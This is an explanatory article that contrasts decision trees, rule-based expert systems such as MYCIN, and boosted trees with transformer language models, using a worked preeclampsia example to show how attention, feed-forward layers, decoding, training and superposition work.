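# Whether large language models reason by if-then rules or by parallel statistical processing, and how they differ from decision trees

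## Decision trees, rule systems and the question asked of language models

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A decision tree is an older and much simpler program. It sends a case through a sequence of tests, each of which picks one branch, until the case reaches a leaf that holds an answer. People who watch a language model work out a diagnosis or apply a contract clause often wonder whether it follows if-then rules, as a tree or a flow chart does, or combines many statistical associations at once.

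Language models are closer to parallel statistical processing than to if-then rules. Current models are transformers, a neural network design that runs the same layers of arithmetic over every input and adds up many graded influences in parallel. The program contains no list of tests on symptoms or clauses. Still, training can produce components that behave like weak rules, and a model that writes out its steps and reads them back can carry out a procedure one step at a time. This answer is incomplete, partly because the question combines several questions. Knowing exactly what a decision tree and a rule system do helps to separate them.

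### One patient, one path

Preeclampsia is a dangerous condition of pregnancy that combines high blood pressure with signs of trouble in the kidneys or other organs. It affects an estimated 3–13% of pregnancies worldwide (Farrar, Abdelmohsen and colleagues, *Renewed focus on reducing the burden of pre-eclampsia*, 2026). The decision tree below screens for it with five yes-or-no tests. It simplifies the criteria in *Gestational Hypertension and Preeclampsia*, a 2020 bulletin from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG).

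1. Is the pregnancy past 20 weeks? If not, stop: consider another diagnosis.
2. Has a woman with previously normal blood pressure had two readings, at least four hours apart, of 140 or more (upper figure) or 90 or more (lower figure)? If not, stop: no preeclampsia at present.
3. Has the pressure reached 160 (upper) or 110 (lower)? If so, stop: preeclampsia with severe features.
4. Does the urine contain 300 mg or more of protein over 24 hours? If so, stop: preeclampsia.
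5. Is there some other sign of organ trouble, such as a platelet count below 100,000 per microlitre, fluid in the lungs, or a new headache that medication does not relieve? If so, preeclampsia. If not, gestational hypertension, which is high blood pressure without the rest.

For example, a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant and previously had normal blood pressure has a reading of 148/94 in the morning and 150/92 six hours later. She has almost no protein in her urine and a platelet count of 90,000. She starts at the top of the tree, called the root. She is past 20 weeks, so she goes on to the second test, which her two readings pass. They are below 160/110, so she goes on to the protein test. That is negative, so she goes on to the platelet test, where her low count leads to the leaf marked "preeclampsia".

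If only her readings changed, to 138/88, she would stop at the second test. Her platelet count would still be just as low and just as worrying, but the tree would not test it. A single tree's answer depends only on the tests along one path.

The example is an illustration, not a guide to treatment. Farrar and colleagues cite a review of 15 guidelines that found differing definitions of the condition. They also report a consultation in which experts proposed that any new definition cover the first six weeks after birth and damage to organs other than the kidneys. If a committee adopts that proposal, someone will have to edit the tree by hand.

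### How a tree is learned

Most decision trees in machine learning are built from past cases by an algorithm rather than by a committee. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, part of the manual for a popular Python library, describes the standard method, a version of CART ("classification and regression trees"). The algorithm starts with all the cases in one group. It considers every candidate test of the form "is this measurement at or below this threshold?", measures how well each one would separate the outcomes, and uses the best one to split the group in two. It then repeats the process on each of the smaller groups.

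Decision trees commonly use Gini impurity to measure how well a question separates the outcomes. A group's Gini impurity is the chance of mislabelling a case drawn at random from the group, using a label also drawn at random from it. For outcomes with proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of p(1 − p) over the outcomes. A group with only one outcome has impurity zero.

Suppose there are ten patients, four of whom turned out to have preeclampsia. The impurity is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Suppose also that five of the ten had upper blood pressures between 112 and 132, and that none of these five had the condition, while the other five had pressures between 144 and 162, and four of them did. Splitting on blood pressure gives one heap with impurity 0 and another with impurity 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The algorithm weights each by its share of the cases:

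5/10 × 0 + 5/10 × 0.32 = 0.16.

Splitting on blood pressure cuts the impurity from 0.48 to 0.16. A test such as "is this a first pregnancy?" might instead split the cases evenly, with two of the four positive cases on each side. Each half would then have an impurity of 0.48, so the weighted impurity would still be 0.48. Blood pressure therefore becomes the root.

CART puts the threshold halfway between two neighbouring data points, as Biau, Scornet and Welbl explain in *Neural Random Forests* (2016). Here the threshold is 138, halfway between 132 and 144. No physician chose this value, and adding an eleventh patient to the data could change it.

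The procedure stops when the tree reaches a depth limit or the groups become too small to divide. If it stops after this one split, the high-pressure leaf holds five training cases, four of them positive, so the tree gives any new patient who reaches that leaf a 0.8 probability of having the condition. A learned tree can therefore be read as a set of if-then rules, but its tests, thresholds and leaf probabilities all come from counts of training cases.

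The method is also greedy, meaning that it picks the best test at each node without checking whether a worse test now would permit a better one later. According to scikit-learn, finding the best tree overall is NP-complete under several definitions of "best". In practice, this means no known method stays fast as the problem grows, so the greedy method is the usual compromise. One drawback is that small changes in the data can yield an entirely different tree.

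In return, a decision tree is easy to read. Every path from root to leaf can be written as a sentence of the form "if this and this and not that, then the answer is so-and-so". The tree-learning program C4.5 automatically converts a finished tree into if-then rules, then drops any condition whose removal makes a rule more accurate. People who hope or fear that a language model is "just a big decision tree" usually have this property in mind, and imagine that somebody could print out the model's rules.

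### Rules that chain

Before learned models took over, the main way to get expertise into a computer was to interview experts and write down their rules. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on which drugs to give patients with bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes its two main parts as a knowledge base, which held the medical facts and rules, and an inference engine, a general procedure for applying rules on any subject.

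A rule had the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude there is evidence that C is true". One rule's conclusion can serve as another rule's condition. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and the fact A, the program derives C. This reasoning from data to conclusion is called forward chaining. MYCIN mostly worked in the opposite direction, starting from a possible conclusion and working back to the facts that would establish it. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a program using this method proves a goal by first checking whether it is already among the known facts. If it isn't, the program finds a rule that concludes it and tries to prove each of that rule's conditions in the same way. If no rule concludes the goal, the program asks the user.

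The preeclampsia criteria convert easily into if-then rules. One rule concludes "new hypertension" from the blood pressure readings and the week of pregnancy. A second concludes "preeclampsia" from new hypertension plus protein in the urine, and a third concludes the same from new hypertension plus a low platelet count. Working back from "preeclampsia", the engine would try the second rule, which depends on new hypertension, so it would turn to the first rule and request the blood pressure readings. If the protein test then came back negative, it would try the third rule. The rules give the same result as the tree but are organised differently. A tree fixes the order of all its tests in advance, so a new test needs a place in the branching, whereas a rule base can be extended by adding a line.

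That convenience mattered a great deal to the MYCIN team. They had first considered a network of linked facts, found it hard to build for a subject as untidy as infectious disease, and turned to rules because their medical collaborators could follow a chain of rules and criticise it. The format was hardly new. Buchanan and Shortliffe point to Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that pair symptoms with prognoses in if-then form. (One of the prognoses is that the patient will die suddenly.)

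MYCIN's rules, however, had precise conditions but drew conclusions with degrees of certainty, so the system was not strictly logical. The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Systems* reproduces its Rule 27: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is "suggestive evidence" of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. The team wrote rules this way because few medical questions have a procedure that guarantees the right answer.

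### Many trees, one sum

Collections of decision trees have largely replaced single trees. A random forest, in the version that Biau and colleagues describe, consists of many trees that differ because each is built from a random sample of the cases and each split considers only a small random subset of the measurements. The forest makes a prediction by running the new case through every tree and averaging the results. The case still follows one path through each tree, but a computer can run all the trees in parallel.

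Boosted trees go further, since they add where a forest averages. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, present what became one of the standard programs. Its prediction is a sum,

ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x),

where each f is a small tree and each leaf holds a number, positive or negative, in place of a verdict. The program builds the trees one after another, and each new tree aims to correct what the sum so far gets wrong.

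The ten patients from before show how a leaf gets its number. Before there are any trees, let the model give everyone a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero. For a yes-or-no outcome the program computes two quantities for each patient: g, the predicted probability minus the true outcome (1 or 0), and h, the probability times one minus itself. Writing G and H for the totals of g and h over the patients in a leaf, the best score for that leaf is

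w = −G / (H + λ),

where λ is a constant that holds the scores down. Set it to 1. In the high-pressure leaf, with four positives among five, G is 5 × 0.5 − 4 = −1.5 and H is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so the score is 1.5 / 2.25, or about 0.67. In the low-pressure leaf G is 2.5 and the score comes to about −1.11. To turn a score into a probability, the model applies the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−score), which gives 0.66 and 0.25. A single tree would have said 0.8 and 0. The first boosted tree moves only part of the way and leaves room for others, and in practice an extra setting usually shrinks its contribution further.

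If a second tree, which tests for protein, contributes −0.4 for the woman from the earlier example, and a third, which tests platelets, contributes +0.9 (both numbers are invented), her total is 1.17 and her probability about 0.76. The protein result counted against the diagnosis and the platelets counted for it, and her probability depends on the sum rather than on any single test. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains that when there are more than two possible answers, the program grows a separate tree for each answer in every round and passes the totals through softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. A language model computes its scores very differently, but it also uses softmax to turn its logits, the raw scores for each candidate next token, into probabilities.

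These methods are still in use. By Chen and Guestrin's count, 17 of the 29 winning entries that the competition site Kaggle described on its blog in 2015 used XGBoost. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees with neural networks on 3,030 tabular datasets, the largest such collection so far, and found no overall winner. Every model ran at default or standard settings, so careful tuning might change the order on a given dataset. One of the models, TabPFN, is a transformer trained on millions of synthetic tables. It handles only small and medium-sized tables, so it was tested on 1,815 of the datasets. Trees and transformers are therefore alternatives for tabular data but not for running text, and language models did not develop from tree learning.

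### Three contrasts that the question runs together

The examples of decision trees, MYCIN and boosting show that asking whether a system uses "if-then rules or parallel statistical processing" involves at least three separate choices, not just one between two options. A system can combine these choices in almost any way.

One question is whether the system follows one branch and ignores the others or computes everything side by side. This is easy to change without changing any of the system's answers. Biau and colleagues show that any regression tree (a tree whose leaves hold numbers) can be rewritten as a small neural network. If the preeclampsia tree is rewritten this way, with each of its five questions coded as a number, the network's first layer has five units, one per test. Each unit gives +1 or −1 depending on which side of the test the patient falls. All five do this at once, including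 those for tests the patient would never have reached in the tree. The second layer has six units, one per leaf. Each adds up the results on its own path, flipping the sign wherever the path requires a "no", then subtracts the length of the path and adds one half.

For the woman with the low platelets, the path has five tests. All five match, so her leaf's unit receives 5 − 5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which is above zero, and the unit switches on. If one test had gone the other way, the unit would have received 3 − 5 + 0.5 = −1.5 and stayed off. An addition followed by a threshold replaces the "and" in "if this and this and this". The network's output is identical to the tree's for every possible patient, so one has to look inside a system, not just at its answers, to tell whether it branches or computes in parallel.

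Another choice is between all-or-nothing and graded influence. A threshold discards information about how far past it a case lies. For example, ACOG reports that 71% of 1+ readings on the dipstick test for protein in urine are false positives when checked against a 24-hour collection, and that even 3+ readings may be false in 7% of cases. Its criteria set the cutoff at 2+ when no better test is available, so a decision tree using that cutoff would treat 2+ and 3+ the same.

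Screening for preeclampsia early in pregnancy, months before any symptoms, allows a comparison between if-then rules and graded evidence. Under the British NICE guideline, as *Preeclampsia Prevention by Timed Birth at Term* describes it, a woman is at high risk if she has at least one of five major risk factors or two of five moderate ones. A rival "competing-risks" model combines her characteristics into an individual risk. In the figures that *Prenatal screening for pre‐eclampsia* collects, the checklist catches 39% of the cases that lead to birth before 37 weeks, and the full model catches 80%, both with about 10% false positives. Nearly all of the gain came from the model's added blood tests, blood pressure and ultrasound measurements, since with the mother's characteristics alone it catches 41%. *Preeclampsia Screening*, a review that takes the checklist's 39% from a study of 8,775 pregnancies,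 also bases its case for individual models on the added measurements.

Grading still has a practical advantage when there are many factors to combine. A tree that tests the moderate factors one at a time needs fifteen leaves to express even "at least two of five", whereas a sum needs one addition and one comparison. With thousands of weak clues, as in a page of text, only the sum is feasible to build.

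The remaining choice is whether people write a system's content or training extracts it from data. Rules can come from either source, so "rules" and "statistics" are not opposites here. A committee wrote the preeclampsia tree and the ten-patient tree came from counting, but a reader could not tell this from the diagrams. A neural network's arithmetic is also as deterministic as a tree's. With the same weights (the numbers that training has fixed) and the same input, it computes the same scores. Chance enters afterwards, if the program picks the next word at random according to the probabilities. "Statistical" describes where the weights came from and how to read the output.

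| System | Order of work | Influence of each clue | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia tree | One branch at a time | All-or-nothing | A committee's criteria |
| Tree from past cases | One branch at a time | All-or-nothing tests, a probability at the leaf | Training data |
| MYCIN | Chains of rules, back from a goal | Crisp conditions, graded conclusions | Physicians' judgement |
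| Boosted trees | One branch within each tree, a sum across trees | Graded in total | Training data |
| Transformer language model | Layers of arithmetic, side by side | Mostly graded | Training data |

### Three levels at which to ask it

A small decision tree is the same at every level of description, because the tests in its diagram are both the tests the program runs and the explanation for its result. A language model has at least three levels of description, and the answer to "does it use if-then rules?" can be different at each. Suppose someone types in the details of the woman at 31 weeks and asks for a diagnosis.

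The model turns the text into numbers and performs the multiplications and additions that its designers specified. It would perform the same kinds of operations on a question about sonnets, and none is specific to blood pressure. That alone does not distinguish it from a rule system, because MYCIN's inference engine contained nothing specific to bacteria either. Both store their medical knowledge as data, MYCIN in its knowledge base and the language model in its weights. The difference is that a person could open MYCIN's knowledge base and read Rule 27, while nobody can read a rule from several billion weights just by looking at them.

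The question therefore has to be asked about the mechanisms a model has learned. Training may have produced a component that becomes active when the text describes high blood pressure in pregnancy and raises the logit for "preeclampsia". It may instead have produced a cruder component that responds whenever the words "pregnant" and "headache" occur together, or many weak influences of both kinds. Only experiments can distinguish these possibilities, because more than one procedure can produce correct answers, as the tree-to-network construction shows. A component that becomes active at the right moment may also have no effect on the output, so researchers need to suppress or alter it and check whether the output changes as their account of the mechanism predicts.

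Finally, a model may write out its reasoning when it is prompted to explain itself or has been trained to think before it answers. It may write that the blood pressure readings exceed 140/90 on two occasions, that there is no protein in the urine, that a low platelet count meets the criteria anyway, and that the diagnosis is therefore preeclampsia. This written chain of rules is as explicit as any in MYCIN. It can also affect the answer, because the model takes its own earlier words as input and can use a conclusion it has written as a premise for the next step.

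MYCIN could explain its advice using the rules that had produced it. A language model instead generates its explanation the same way it generates everything else, one probable token after another. The written steps may be how it reached the diagnosis, or they may be a plausible account of a diagnosis that the parallel arithmetic had already settled, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

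## How a transformer computes the next word

A language model answers a prompt by repeating one calculation, called the forward pass. Each pass takes all the text so far and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. A separate step then picks one token and adds it to the text before the next pass.

The example below shows how a transformer computes the first word of its answer to a shortened version of the earlier case: "Pregnant, 31 weeks, platelets low, urine normal. Diagnosis:". The numbers are invented and the vectors are tiny, but a real model performs the same operations.

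### From text to vectors

Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an identifying number. Tokenizers can split words in odd places. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The list of possible tokens is long but fixed. Solar Open 2, a recent model trained with extra Korean text, has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

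The identifying numbers are only labels, and token 71 has nothing in common with token 72. So the model's first step exchanges each label for a vector, a list of numbers that training has set. In Solar Open 2 each vector has 4,096 entries. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the starting vector at position i as

xᵢ = WE(wᵢ) + PE(i),

where wᵢ is the token at that position, WE looks up the token's vector in a table, and PE adds a vector that encodes the position, so that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" start out different. (Some models, Solar Open 2 among them, do without PE.) The lookup is as rule-like as anything in a rule base: if the token is number 359, use row 359.

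### Attention

The table gives "low" the same vector in "platelets low" as in "lights low". Attention layers supply the context by moving information between positions. At each position, the layer multiplies the vector xᵢ by three matrices of learned weights to make a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ.

It then scores every pair of positions by how well the query at position i matches the key at position j:

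sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d.

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and d is the number of entries in a query. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax turns the scores for position i into weights that add up to one, and the output is a weighted average of the values, passed through one more learned matrix:

αᵢⱼ = e^sᵢⱼ / Σₘ e^sᵢₘ,  yᵢ = W_O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

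Here Σₘ sums over the positions available to position i. In a model that generates text, those are position i itself and the ones before it. The program sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

In the example, position i is the colon after "Diagnosis". Suppose that only two earlier tokens matter, "low" (of the platelets) and "normal" (of the urine), with scores of 2 and 0. Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. If the value vectors are (1, 0) for "low" and (0, 1) for "normal", and W_O changes nothing, the layer's output is (0.88, 0.12).

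If the text had "lowish" instead and the first score dropped to 1, the weights would become 0.73 and 0.27. At a score of 0 they would be equal, and at −1 they would be 0.27 and 0.73. As the score falls, influence shifts gradually from the first clue to the second. A tree that tested whether the first score was above 1.5 would instead switch completely from one branch to the other when the score dropped from 2 to 1.

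An attention layer could be built to work like the tree. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe variants called hard attention, one of which takes the position with the highest score and ignores the rest. Theorists study these variants, but of the standard types, only softmax attention is widely used in practice. Softmax can still come close to hard attention, because a big enough gap between scores gives one position nearly all the weight. With scores of 8 and 0, the first position gets 99.97%.

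A layer also contains many attention heads, each with its own matrices and so its own pattern of weights. Solar Open 2 has 64 query heads in a layer. The heads run in parallel, and each adds its result to the vector at the position (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). One head's contribution can therefore reinforce or cancel another's.

### The feed-forward layer

After attention has mixed information from different positions, the feed-forward layer processes each position separately:

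ff(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned vectors, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Many current models use a smoother function in place of ReLU. Each row of W₁, together with the corresponding entry in b₁, defines one neuron.

A neuron with the row (1, 0) and the entry −0.5 computes 1 × 0.88 + 0 × 0.12 − 0.5 = 0.38 from the attention output in the example. With "lowish" in the text, it computes 0.23. When the two clues have equal weight or the first is weaker, it computes 0. The neuron adds this value times the matching column of W₂ to the output. If that column is (0, 2), the neuron adds (0, 0.76) in the first case, (0, 0.46) in the second, and nothing in the third.

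A neuron in the feed-forward layer is the closest thing in the standard design to an if-then rule. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) notes that one can interpret the layer as a key-value operation. On that reading, a row of W₁ is a pattern, and a column of W₂ is what the layer adds when that pattern appears. The neuron has a threshold, like a test in a decision tree, but above the threshold its effect grows with the strength of the match. One can also treat the bend at the threshold as a branch, as the next section does. The layer also runs all its neurons on every position and adds up their outputs.

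### A running sum, and a real branch

Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the vector after layer ℓ as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward),

where each Δ is that part's contribution. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Real models also rescale the vector at various points, and some recent ones, such as DeepSeek-V4, keep several streams and mix them.

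The formula resembles the one for boosted trees, except that each boosted tree takes the original measurements as input, while each transformer layer takes the total so far. A later layer can therefore use an earlier layer's result, much as one MYCIN rule could use another's conclusion. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, that has 12 of these layers, while Solar Open 2 has 48.

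The usual statement that a transformer runs the same arithmetic on every input needs a correction for many of the largest current models. In a "mixture of experts", a layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, formulates it, the router scores every expert against the token's vector, keeps the k highest-scoring ones, and computes

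y = x + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where the sum covers only those k experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight, a softmax over the chosen experts' scores. Qwen3-235B-A22B picks 8 of 128 experts and Kimi K2 picks 8 of 384. The savings are large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses 49 billion of them for any one token.

That is literal branching, since most of the network doesn't run. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 picks experts by applying a fixed formula to the token's ID number, which amounts to an explicit if-then rule, though not one with any meaning a reader could use. Even so, a mixture of experts does not work much like a decision tree. The router chooses again for every token at every layer that has one, and a single Qwen3 layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight experts. The layer blends the outputs of the chosen eight,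 and the arithmetic inside each expert is still graded. A small change in the input can swap the eighth-ranked expert for the ninth, but the expert swapped in or out never has more than an eighth of the total weight.

### From the last vector to a word

After the last layer, the model takes the vector h at the final position and compares it with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary:

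z = W_U h + b.

The entries of z are the logits. Suppose h has come out as (2, 1), b is zero, and the vocabulary has just three tokens. If the rows of W_U are (1, 1) for "preeclampsia", (1, 0) for "hypertension" and (1, −2) for "migraine", the logits are 3, 2 and 0. Softmax then gives the probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

T is a setting called temperature. With T at 1, the three exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, they add up to 28.47, and the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (their sum exceeds 1 because of rounding). Every probability depends on all the logits. If some layer had added 0.5 to the logit for "hypertension", the probability of "preeclampsia" would have fallen to 0.60 even though its own logit was unchanged.

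The forward pass ends here, with a list of probabilities and no word. Choosing the word is the job of a separate procedure, the decoder. A greedy decoder takes the most probable token. A sampling decoder draws a number between 0 and 1 and checks where it falls: below 0.71 means "preeclampsia", from there to 0.96 "hypertension", and above that "migraine". Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, show how temperature reshapes the odds before the draw. Applied to the logits here, it does the following:

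| Temperature | "preeclampsia" | "hypertension" | "migraine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. A top-p setting of 0.9 would exclude "migraine" and share its 4% between the other two.

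At temperature 1, about three runs in ten would start with something other than "preeclampsia", although the network had done the same calculation each time. Hydari and Iqbal argue that a standard transformer doesn't search or branch at random within a forward pass, so a changed answer doesn't show that the pass followed a different line of reasoning, though people sometimes assume it does. The later text may well differ in substance, because the chosen token, such as "hypertension", becomes part of the input to the next pass.

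### Deterministic arithmetic, varying answers

The draw is only pseudo-random, so restarting the generator from the same seed, with everything else held fixed, produces the same text. Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, removes the draw, but most commercial services still don't give identical answers every time.

Horace He tested this in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025. He gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

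The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The last digits of a logit therefore depend on how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference, but it can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. When He substituted routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

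So the calculation is deterministic once the conditions are fully specified, but an ordinary user can't specify them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% at the usual numerical precision, but it hardly varied at a higher precision. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average slowdown from making output reproducible in its software at about 34%. *DeepSeek-V4* reports routines built for exact reproducibility, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes prompts whose output changes depending on whether they run alone or in a batch.

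Almost all of the network's arithmetic is smooth, but picking the top token is an all-or-nothing test. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small change in their scores can switch the choice, just as a change in the reading from 139 to 140 can switch the preeclampsia tree's result.

### What runs side by side and what has to wait

"Parallel" describes only part of this process. Within an attention layer, all the heads can work at once, and so can all the positions, because each depends only on the previous layer's vectors. Within a feed-forward layer, all the neurons and all the positions can work at once. A prompt of a thousand tokens therefore goes through a layer together. Earlier language networks, called recurrent networks, had to take in a text word by word, and Keller and Eisenmann count the removal of that bottleneck among the transformer's two main advances. (The other was better access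 to words far back in the text.)

The layers run in series. A layer can't start on a position until the layer below has finished that position and the earlier ones that attention draws on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, has 43 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) counts these parts as 86 sublayers. Every token goes through all 86 in the same order, whether the question is hard or trivial, while the preeclampsia tree stops as soon as a test settles the case. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the transformer's style of computing as "parallel, fixed-depth", and the fixed depth limits what a single pass can compute.

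The model also produces output tokens one at a time, because each pass needs the last chosen token as input. A 500-token answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash ordinarily takes 500 passes, or 43,000 sublayers one after another. Engineers speed this up by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model needn't compute them again. They also use speculative decoding, in which a smaller model proposes several tokens for the large one to check together. With either method, each token still depends on the ones before it.

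### How training sets the weights

No one writes the matrices in these formulas. They start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them by having the model predict text that already exists. At each position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The error, or loss, is

L = −ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a training text has "hypertension" where the example model gave "preeclampsia" 0.71 and "hypertension" 0.26. The loss is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. Had the model given "hypertension" 0.9, it would have been about 0.11.

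Gradient descent reduces the loss by changing every weight w a little in the direction that helps:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w.

The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss would rise if w increased, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation finds all the derivatives by working back from the output one layer at a time. The derivative for each logit is the predicted probability minus the true outcome, which gives 0.71 for "preeclampsia", −0.74 for "hypertension" and 0.04 for "migraine". The step therefore changes the weights to lower the logits for "preeclampsia" and "migraine" and raise the logit for "hypertension".

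This error is the quantity g from boosted trees. Boosting uses it to add another tree, while gradient descent uses it to slightly adjust weights throughout the network, repeating this with each batch of text. *DeepSeek-V4* reports training its larger model on 33 trillion tokens.

Gradient descent also helps explain why a transformer's clues have graded effects. A yes-or-no test has no useful derivative, because moving its threshold slightly usually changes nothing and occasionally flips the answer. CART avoids this problem by trying every candidate threshold, which would be impractical for billions of interacting weights. Designers of language models therefore prefer operations whose output changes smoothly. Mixture-of-experts models do include a hard choice, since a router picks which experts process each token. Li points out that the experts it doesn't pick get no gradient from that token,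 so some may go untrained for long periods unless designers add mechanisms to spread the load.

A model trained only to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Keller and Eisenmann distinguish three kinds of further training. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the kind of answer that human raters prefer more probable. Reasoning training rewards a model for writing useful intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained separate models for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, and finally trained a single model to match them all. These stages keep the same architecture and, like the initial training, change its weights without adding a rule base.

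The result is statistical in its origin and output, but it isn't a table of frequencies. The 0.8 at the single tree's leaf came from counting training patients, while the 0.71 doesn't come from a count. For most texts there would be nothing to count. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of 20 tokens, so nearly every long prompt is new and the model has to generalise from similar text. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities also reflect which answers earned rewards, so they aren't estimates of what a typical writer would say next.

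Some critics argue that because a language model is trained to predict the next token, it can only be stitching together words that tend to occur near each other. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple objective can produce complicated ways of achieving it, as evolution did with survival and reproduction. Their reply is sound, since predicting the word after "Diagnosis:" is easier for a system that has worked out the diagnosis, and training could therefore favour a mechanism for doing that. Whether a given model has such a mechanism depends on its weights and can't be determined from the training objective alone.

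### Where a fact is kept

In the preeclampsia tree, the platelet threshold sits at one node, so someone can edit it there and know that the change will affect only patients who reach that node. A transformer generally spreads a fact about platelets across weights in many heads and neurons in many layers, and it also uses each of those weights to process text about other subjects. Except in a mixture of experts, a feed-forward layer uses all of its weights to process every token.

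Most neurons don't stand for one recognisable thing. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Keller and Eisenmann describe an attempt to have GPT-4 write a plain-language description of what activates each neuron in GPT-2. The descriptions fitted well for more than a thousand neurons but failed for the vast majority.

The leading explanation is superposition. In the usual account, a feature is a direction in the space of activations (the numbers computed for a particular input), and a layer's vector is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, so if a network represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained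 a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

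The pentagon shows how this works and how it can fail. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, the readouts for its two absent neighbours are 0.31, and the readouts for the two far directions are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and applying ReLU sets all the false ones to zero and leaves the true one at 0.69. If two features that aren't neighbours are present together, their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along the direction between them, with strength 0.62. After the same subtraction and ReLU, the readout for the absent feature between them is positive, and the readouts for the two present features are zero. Researchers call this interference. A network can tolerate it if such coincidences are rare, and most topics are absent from most text.

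Large models have room for far more directions that are almost at right angles, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Solar Open 2 has 4,096 dimensions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the feed-forward neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used 30 million features, many of which they could label with a recognisable concept. The researchers chose that number, and the substitute only approximates the original, so 30 million is not a count of the features in the model itself.

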